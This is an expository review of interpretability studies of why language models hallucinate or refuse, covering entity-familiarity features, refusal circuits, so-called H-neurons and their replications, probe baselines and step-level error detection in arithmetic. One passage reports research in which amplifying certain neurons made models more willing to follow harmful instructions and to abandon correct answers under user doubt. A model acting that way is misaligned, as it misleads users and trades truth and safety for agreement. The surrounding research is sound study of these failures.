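Developers train chat models to decline some questions, so a model that lacks a fact doesn't have to invent one. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal behind whether a model answers or declines. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

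For each sparse autoencoder feature $j$ and entity type $t$, they measured how often the feature was active on the last token of known and of unknown names. The difference is the separation score, and they picked the feature whose worst score across the four types was highest:

$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j \min_t s_{j,t}$$

Reversing the subtraction gives the best feature for unknown names. Taking the minimum score across the four topics is a good safeguard against the problem "keys" caused in GPT-2, because a feature that responds to only one topic scores badly on the other three. Features active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens were also excluded.

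One of the two resulting features tends to be active on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the other on unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". In Gemma 2 2B, the best features appear around layer 9. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-name features were active more often on these.

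To test whether the features affect refusals, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities and compared the results with steering on ten random features at the same strength. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time, while strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. Removing the unknown-name direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream reduced refusals greatly. The steering vectors were large, around twice the length of the activation itself, so the removal experiment is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction.

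The features also affect recall. Some attention heads in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B extract attributes, and they attend more to the names of known entities than to unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the unknown-name feature on a known name reduced this attention, while strengthening the known-name feature increased it. An unfamiliar name can therefore weaken attribute extraction as well as prompt a refusal.

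All of this concerns familiarity with a name, but a model may be familiar with a name and still lack the fact in question. To study actual errors, Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, excluding refusals. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73, far from the near-perfect split between known and unknown names. It is also active on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation".

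### A familiar name that switches off refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could explain why familiarity causes errors. They replaced the model's feedforward neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, traced how these features influence one another on single prompts, and tested the resulting hypotheses in the original model.

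When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds with an apology and a statement that it has no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features drives this response. The chat format alone activates them, so the model refuses by default. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball" because features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

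The natural hallucination in the study fits this circuit. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study. The known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inactive for Batson. Suppressing them strongly enough on the Karpathy prompt made the model decline. On this account, the name is familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, and the model then names the most plausible paper it can.

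This is one hallucination in one model, and the repair only turns a false answer into a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also report that activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and that the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. They conclude that the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

Not all models refuse by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and refused 147. All the refused questions were about things after the training data ended. Kazei found a feature that was active on all the refusals and about half of the wrong answers, but found no comparable feature for wrong answers. This model seems to answer by default, with a cue such as a recent year triggering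 refusal.

Steering Qwen along the refusal direction often changed only the opening of its answer. After steering, 97% of wrong answers began with a typical refusal phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening word had about the same result. Steering in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, so suppressing a refusal rarely recovers the correct fact.

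Kazei also compared each probe with classifiers that see only the question's text and category. Qwen's activations added 7.4 percentage points of accuracy in distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, but only 2.4 points, within the noise, in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the gain in distinguishing right from wrong answers was 4.4 points for Qwen and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. How much activations reveal about errors appears to depend a good deal on the model.

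### Falsehoods that look like true recall

Whether a model's internals reveal an error also depends on the kind of error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, which can be just as active when the answer is false. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model with no information about her may guess "Portland". Given the same prompt about Barack Obama, it may answer "Chicago", which is also wrong but which the model strongly associates with Obama.

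They tested this on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata. For each prompt, they blocked attention from later tokens to the subject and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two probability distributions. They classed a false answer as an associated hallucination if its shift was above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination if it was below. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

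Internally, the associated hallucinations closely resembled correct answers. The subject's activation had about the same norm in both, while in unassociated hallucinations the norm was up to 5% smaller in the middle layers. By layer 25, the final-token activations of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations. The average was about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations, presumably because too little information about the subject had reached the final token to distinguish the prompts.

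Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Information given to the detector | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's popularity (Wikipedia page views) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
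| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Page views, a measure of a subject's popularity, are enough on their own to detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as any probe, without access to the model. In the least popular third of subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations, compared with 34% in the most popular third. A probe trained on a mixture of errors can therefore score well largely by detecting obscure subjects, and so could a set of neurons said to signal hallucination.

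For associated hallucinations, page views have no predictive value, while the best probe reaches 0.69 (0.63 in Mistral). So the activations contain a little information about these errors that popularity cannot explain, though some of it could reflect which relations the model tends to get wrong.

Associated falsehoods resemble true answers because the model produces both through the same steps. The early layers enrich the subject, attention carries the result forward, and the upper layers extract a strongly associated word. If the model's strongest association is wrong, it can produce a false answer without any step malfunctioning, and there may be no internal difference to find.

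Part of the resemblance also comes from the labels. Cheang and colleagues labeled a hallucination "associated" if it depended on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer did, so these hallucinations were bound to look like correct answers in any test of that dependence. They acknowledge this problem for attention and offer tests that corrupt the subject's activation as independent support. But that activation reaches the last token only through attention, so these tests largely measure the same thing. The popularity and detector results are more convincing evidence of the resemblance.

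The threshold is also strict because it is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it. The unassociated group therefore probably includes errors where the model used the subject about as much as it does in ordinary recall. This may be partly why only 16% of Llama's errors count as associated, while Yu and colleagues classed 78% of Llama-2's as extraction failures. The definitions also differ, since an extraction failure requires the right answer to be present at the subject, while an associated hallucination requires only that the subject strongly affect the output.

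The difference also matters for training. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations. It then refused 82% of new questions of this kind, and also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After the same training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

### Separating ignorance from failed use

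If errors differ this much, comparing all wrong answers with all right ones mixes several contrasts. The most basic distinction is whether the model lacks the fact or fails to use it. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that a model's internal encoding may identify the right answer while the model outputs a wrong one, so the second case is possible. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) trained a linear classifier to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge, and errors from ignorance, and the classifier worked moderately well.

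Failed use is common even in much stronger models. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that fits both scientists, then a decisive detail that rules one out. In a simplified version, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the person "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". They also asked each model two separate questions about the decisive detail, one for each scientist.

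| Model, with little or no reasoning | Wrong choices | Wrong choices with both facts answered correctly | Wrong choices with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 55.1% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 60.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 57.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 78.1% | 0.0% |

The last two columns are shares of each model's errors. More reasoning lowered Claude's error rate to 6.2%, but it still answered correctly about both facts in 36% of the remaining errors. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, so the models can make the comparison when given the facts.

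Every configuration erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so a general preference for famous names does not explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suspect the cause is stronger associations between particular people and particular awards, institutions or fields, but they could not inspect the models' internals and present the result only as behavioural evidence.

Activation-based detectors on a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached an AUROC of 0.66 at best on all questions and 0.73 on those for which the model had both facts. That restriction made the contrast a little clearer, but most of these errors remained hard to detect.

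In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) propose a more general way to sort errors. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it given the original text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four of their questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall roughly 26% to 34%. The original text may sometimes help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

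In a model like Gemini 3 Pro, a right answer that never appears at the subject tokens may still be in the weights, and a different prompt might retrieve it. Yu and colleagues attribute such enrichment failures to missing knowledge, partly because the subjects tend to be obscure. But Gemini 3 Pro encoded facts from the least popular pages nearly as often as facts from the most popular (94.5% against 99.5%). The gap was much larger in how often it recalled the facts it had encoded (63.3% against 84.6%). Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that reasoning-trained models could not recall directly, and at most 20% of facts that were not encoded.

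Asking about the same fact in both directions also gives researchers better pairs to compare. A model may answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reversed ones were no harder for any of the 13 models they tested. In an open model, a researcher could compare activations on the two questions. The fact and its popularity would be the same in both runs, and the correct answer would rule out the explanation that the model simply lacks the fact.

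## Neurons said to signal hallucination

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the well-known claim that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's feedforward neurons are enough to predict whether it is giving a false answer, and that scaling these neurons changes how readily the model goes along with its user. But many false answers can be predicted from the subject's popularity alone, so these neurons may only be detecting obscure subjects. Several groups re-examined the claim in 2026. The neurons still predicted errors, but the evidence that they cause false answers is weak.

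### From trivia questions to a few neurons

Gao and colleagues started from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers. They sampled ten answers from the model for each question and kept only the questions it got right all ten times, or wrong all ten times without declining to answer. This gave 1,000 examples of each kind.

The filter removes answers that were right or wrong by chance in sampling. It also removes every question the model answers correctly only some of the time, so no question appears among both the successes and the failures. A classifier can therefore learn how hard or obscure a question is instead of anything about falsehood.

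GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then marked the answer tokens, such as the name in "The answer is ...". For each token, Gao and colleagues measured how much every feedforward neuron contributed to its layer's output. That output $h$ is a sum of one vector per neuron, the neuron's activation $z_j$ multiplied by its output weights $w_j$. The measure, called CETT, compares the length of one neuron's vector with the length of the whole sum:

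$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\|z_j w_j\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad h = \sum_j z_j w_j$$

If a neuron's activation is 0.5, its weight vector has length 2, and the layer's output has length 20, then the neuron's CETT is 0.5 × 2 / 20 = 0.05. The measure ignores direction, so a neuron that makes the right answer more likely can score the same as one that makes it less likely.

Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. They then trained a classifier to output 1 for the answer tokens of false answers and 0 for everything else, including the answer tokens of true answers. (The paper's equation for these labels has true and false answers the wrong way round, but its text is clear.) The classifier is a linear probe with an added L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of every weight $\theta_j$:

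$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

A large enough $\lambda$ drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons. Gao and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to maximize the sum of the classifier's accuracy on new examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This favoured neurons that the model does not need to answer trivia questions.

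### Detection in six models

To test the classifiers, Gao and colleagues sampled one answer per question and balanced the true and false answers. Besides TriviaQA, they used real Google queries (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about invented things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy from the same number of randomly chosen neurons in parentheses.

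| Model | H-neurons per 1,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
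| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The sets of H-neurons are tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.02 per thousand is about nine of 458,752 neurons. The H-neurons outperformed the random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons, by 7 to 38 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues write that H-neurons outperform random neurons in every model and setting, but for Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities they reached only 43.1% accuracy, below both random neurons and guessing. A badly placed decision threshold alone can't explain this, because it would pull accuracy on a balanced set towards 50% but not below it. At the threshold used, the classifier seems to have flagged sound responses more often than fabricated ones.

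The high scores in the same column are also less impressive than they look. A question about an invented medicine has no right answer, so a sound response must decline or challenge it. The classifier therefore only has to distinguish answers from refusals, which anyone could do by reading the text.

### A tendency to comply

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the model ran. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, gave up a right answer when the user doubted it, and obeyed harmful instructions. All four rates generally rose with the factor. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Some curves were uneven, and in Gemma-3-4B the rate of giving in to the user's doubts rose and then fell.

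From this, Gao and colleagues infer that H-neurons encode over-compliance, a general tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so sacrifices truth or safety. On this account, a model invents an answer because the user expects one. Damage to the model probably doesn't explain the whole trend, since suppressing and amplifying the neurons moved the rates in opposite directions. But they describe no matching experiment with random neurons. One of the four tests can also be interpreted differently, because it counts answering from the supplied text as compliance, which is often what a user wants.

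Gao and colleagues found the neurons using false answers to ordinary factual questions, but none of their four tests measures whether scaling the neurons changes the number of such answers. They also note that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

They also argue that the neurons originate in pretraining, before a model learns to follow instructions. Classifiers trained on the six finished models distinguished true from false answers in the corresponding base models, with AUROCs well above chance on all three question sets. The H-neurons' weights also changed less than average during later training. These results are good evidence that the signal predates instruction training. The evidence that it reflects compliance is weak, because neurons that track how familiar a subject is, as the known-entity features in Gemma 2 do, would also be present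 in the base model.

### Why the selection is partly arbitrary

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They then applied a five-step diagnostic:

1. Check whether each selected neuron is strongly correlated with neurons outside the set.
2. Repeat the selection on resampled data and measure how much the sets overlap.
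3. Compare the selection with the top neurons under an L2 penalty, which charges for squared weights.
4. Compare the effect of changing the selected neurons with that of changing random neurons from the same layers.
5. Compare the sets found on different datasets and models.

Cavus and colleagues replicated the detection result. Using two to nine neurons, they obtained an AUROC in Gemma of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, with slightly lower figures in MedGemma. They say the first two results exceed the original ones, but they compare how far their AUROC exceeds 0.5 with how far the original classifier's accuracy exceeds that of random neurons. These are different quantities, so the comparison shows only that both studies found a signal.

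The first three steps show that the procedure could easily have returned other neurons. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the average overlap between two selections (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either) was 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. Only one of the ten neurons selected on TriviaQA, two of the eight on BioASQ and none of the four on NQ-Open ranked equally high under the L2 penalty.

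An example with two neurons shows why this happens. Suppose neurons A and B always have equal values, and the classifier's weights on them must add up to 2. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty of 2. Now suppose B's values are 1% larger than A's. A weight of 1.98 on B then has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A, so the L1 penalty is lowest when the classifier puts all the weight on B and drops A. If A's values were 1% larger, the classifier would drop B instead. An L2 penalty is 4 for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1, so it keeps both neurons.

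Real neurons are never perfect copies, but Cavus and colleagues cite a proof by the statisticians Zou and Hastie that an L1 penalty also picks more or less arbitrarily from a group of correlated variables. This leads to low agreement with L2, which spreads the weight over the whole group, so that each member drops in the ranking.

However, an overlap of 0.47 means that the data make some neurons more likely to be selected than others, because two random sets of nine neurons out of Gemma's 348,160 would almost never share even one. The seed check on GPT-2's keys features gave a similar result, with a stable group of features whose top member kept changing.

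### Other neurons and other questions

If many neurons carry the signal, a large enough random set should detect it too. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which presents a detector that also selects feedforward neurons, tests this more strictly than the original random baseline did. It compares the selected neurons with 250 random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every set size from 4 to 256. In another comparison, however, random sets performed competitively with the selected one, so the selected neurons are not the only ones that carry the signal.

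*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared selected and random neurons on medical questions. The selected neurons had a clear advantage only in sets smaller than about 50, and none by about 300. The paper also compared neurons ranked by CETT with neurons ranked by a simpler measure of activity. The two lists of 50 had an overlap of at most 0.04, yet both could be used to detect hallucinations almost equally well.

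They conclude that the hallucination signal is spread over many neurons. But their main result pools four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for example, was wrong on 74% of the questions in one dataset and 5% of those in another, so a probe could do well by recognizing which dataset a question came from. We can calculate from the published counts how well the dataset alone predicts an error, by giving every question its dataset's error rate as a score:

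| Model | Best probe, AUROC | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

For PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, knowing only which dataset a question came from predicts hallucination almost as well as the probe does. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested Meditron's detector within a single exam dataset, its AUROC was only 0.61 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other. Llama's probe clearly detects more than the dataset, because its AUROC was 0.859 within one set of exam questions. In the other models, random neurons may do well mainly because the activations of almost any few hundred neurons are enough to distinguish a board exam question from a question about a research abstract.

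Neurons selected to predict hallucination on one kind of question often predict it poorly on another. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on six tasks in five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the training task and 0.563 on the others. They take this as evidence that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. However, the tasks include judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, and Vaddi and Vaddi count every wrong answer as a hallucination. Much of the drop may come from differences between the tasks.

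Cavus and colleagues stayed closer to factual recall, and their classifiers did transfer between the three question sets (TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open), with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. But no neuron was selected for all three sets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none.

### Silencing the neurons

The fourth step of the diagnostic concerns whether these neurons cause false answers. When Cavus and colleagues set the nine selected neurons in Gemma to zero, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.496 to 0.472. They regard this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, because the change is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

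But accuracy fell, whereas silencing neurons that cause false answers should have left it unchanged or raised it. Much of the drop isn't specific to these neurons, since silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 0.482. The significance test compares the silenced model with the unchanged one, so it does not show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. In MedGemma on BioASQ, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, while silencing random neurons raised it by 1.8.

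This result does not refute the compliance hypothesis, because the scoring counts refusals as incorrect. If silencing the neurons makes the model refuse more often, replacing a false answer with a refusal leaves the score unchanged, while replacing a right answer with a refusal lowers it. Accuracy would then fall even though the model gave fewer false answers. Counting right answers, false answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened.

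Cavus and colleagues also selected fewer neurons in Gemma-3-4B than Gao and colleagues did, nine rather than about 35 (estimated from the published proportion). Their replication judged answers by simple text matching and measured accuracy on factual questions rather than compliance. It therefore tests a claim that the original experiments left open, and the two studies' results don't contradict each other.

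Two of the other studies also found little effect. Vaddi and Vaddi set H-neurons to zero in three models, and the rate of wrong answers rose by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). Tripling the neurons' activity changed it by even less. Vankadaru and colleagues found that steering the selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the interval for the difference included zero. None of their 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit, although some included fewer than 50 hallucinations.

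The best evidence for a causal role comes from *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a study of invented references in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. To address the weakness of the L1 penalty, the researchers used CETT with an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties. In the two-neuron example, the L2 part makes the penalty lower for keeping both neurons than for dropping one. They then repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons chosen more than 60% of the time. With shuffled labels, no neuron met this threshold. Each part of a reference had its own set, from 30 neurons for the identifier (DOI) to 224 for the title.

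The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when these researchers silenced the selected neurons or random ones:

| Experiment | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma, TriviaQA | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Cavus and colleagues, MedGemma, BioASQ | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, titles | +6.5 | −16.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, authors | +6.2 | −2.2 |
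| Chen and colleagues, years | −2.0 | −7.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, venues | −6.1 | −6.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, DOIs | +0.6 | −5.5 |

The gains for titles and authors are consistent with the neurons promoting errors. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so 6.5 points is six or seven titles. The model also wrote new references each time and may have cited better-known papers. The large loss after silencing a few random neurons suggests that accuracy varies a lot for such reasons. Across the five fields, the advantage of silencing these neurons over random ones was just short of significant (p = 0.062). Quadrupling the title neurons' activity cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, but it also cut accuracy on every other field to 11% or less, so it may have damaged the model's recall in general.

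The interventions give little reason to think that silencing H-neurons would make a model answer more factual questions correctly. The neurons may still influence whether it answers at all. Correlated neurons complicate the null results, though, because silencing one leaves the others active. Silencing the whole correlated group would be a fairer test, and Cavus and colleagues propose a similar control.

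### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Other hallucination probes have a more basic problem, because the benchmark can reveal the label. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods on six benchmarks. In four of these, the prompt contains a correct or false answer that the model reads rather than generates, so a probe can pick up differences in how correct and false answers are worded.

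On HaluEval, one of the four benchmarks, a score based only on the similarity of the answer texts reached an AUROC of 0.98. It is unclear how this score separates false answers from correct ones, because the printed formula compares a question's false answer with its correct one and so gives only one number per question. A more convincing result comes from a rerun, where one probe's score fell from 0.96 on the ready-made answers to 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report inflation of up to 0.43 across benchmarks, although the drop in this rerun is 0.34.

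They also report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. But their own results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39, so the scores vary more than they suggest. On HaluBench, which they also class as free of ready-made answers, the best simple probes reached 0.91. The text control reached 0.77, so about 0.14 is left to attribute to the activations.

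H-Neurons avoids the most serious form of this problem because Gao and colleagues used answers the model had generated itself. A text-based control would still have been useful, since a question's wording can reveal how obscure it is.

### What activations add to simpler predictors

A probe's AUROC also says little about how much it adds to information that is available without opening the model. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this directly. They built a baseline $S^*$ from the prompt, the answer and its format, the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated samples. They then added a probe of the residual stream, $H$, and calculated the gain:

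$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

In one task, the model had to recall identifiers from two cybersecurity catalogues, and an answer counted as an error if the identifier did not exist. Llama-3.1-8B's activations alone reached a high AUROC of 0.915, but the baseline reached 0.971, and adding the activations raised it by only 0.004. For Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier given only the identifier string reached 0.983. The same identifiers could appear in both training and test data, so a classifier could memorize which ones were fake.

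Activations helped more on multiple-choice questions, where the baseline was weaker. In Llama they raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.808, a gain of 0.039 (interval 0.026 to 0.052). In Qwen the gain was 0.028. The activations therefore contain some information about errors that the output lacks.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and the agreement between samples, the gain from activations grew only because the baseline got worse, and the combined detector got worse too. The random neurons in the H-neurons study are a weaker comparison than any of these baselines, so a lead of 15 percentage points over them does not show that the selected neurons are more informative than the question and the answer's probability.

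## Wrong steps in arithmetic and logic

A model can have every fact it needs and still go wrong partway through a calculation. When researchers at Meta asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)), it correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The model wrote out its working (a chain of thought), so the researchers could see where the error began. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) studies such errors with Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which builds a graph of the computation behind each step and trains a classifier to distinguish the graphs of correct steps from those of wrong ones.

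### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a substitute for a feedforward layer, built from features that are easier to interpret than the original neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a wider layer to produce the same output as the original from the same input $x$, with only a few features active at once:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

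$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The squared term in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalizes differences from the real layer's output, so a transcoder, unlike a sparse autoencoder, learns what the layer does to its input. The other term penalizes feature activity.

Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation $z_i$. Its direct contribution to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is therefore

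$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

If feature $i$ has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the input of feature $j$.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines these contributions into an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the most likely next tokens, and error nodes for the part of each feedforward output that the transcoders fail to reproduce. Its edges are the contributions between nodes. To keep contributions linear when they pass from one token to another, the method fixes every head's attention weights at their values in the original run. The graph can therefore show which information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. If a model adds the wrong number because a head attended to the wrong bracket, the graph will show the number's influence but not the cause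 of the mistake.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only the most influential nodes. Let $A$ hold the absolute edge weights, scaled so that the edges into each node sum to 1. The total influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is then an entry of

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

### The four stages

1. **Replace the feedforward layers.** Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of Llama's 32 layers. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 strongest active at each token.
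2. **Build a graph for each step.** They traced influence back from up to ten likely next tokens at the end of the step.
3. **Summarize the graph.** They pruned it to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then computed a fixed list of statistics. These include the number of active features, the probability of the top next token, the average and maximum activation, the influence of the error nodes, the density of edges and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.
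4. **Train a classifier.** A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, predicts from these statistics whether the step is wrong.

The classifier gets almost no information about what individual features represent, so any recognizable signature of wrong steps has to appear in the graph's overall shape and activity.

### How the steps were labelled

Zhao and colleagues generated arithmetic and Boolean expressions with 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators, usually 10,000 of each length, and checked Llama's steps in two ways. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged each step. The researchers also asked the smaller model to write out the simplified expression after each step, and a program checked whether its value still matched the original's. For example, (3+5)\*2 should become 8\*2 after the first step. They kept a step only if both methods gave it the same label.

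For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the researchers used the larger model as a judge and reviewed some labels by hand. On a sample of about 700 arithmetic and Boolean steps, human annotators agreed with one another 87.3% of the time and with the judge 84.1% of the time. Most disagreements were about steps after an initial error, where a calculation can be valid but start from a wrong number. The researchers therefore discarded everything after the first wrong step.

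The agreement rule makes the labels cleaner but seems to remove most of the errors. The reported accuracy implies that Llama gave about 3,900 wrong final answers to the Boolean expressions with five or more operators. Each wrong solution must contain a first wrong step, yet the dataset has only about 250 wrong Boolean steps. For arithmetic, the figures are about 9,250 wrong answers and 1,900 wrong steps. CRV's results therefore apply to errors clear enough for both methods to catch.

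Llama got 319 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems wrong, but the dataset contains about 577 steps that the judge marked as wrong, with at most one per solution. At least 258 solutions with the right final answer must therefore contain one of these steps. Some may be real errors that the model recovered from, but others are probably mistakes by the judge.

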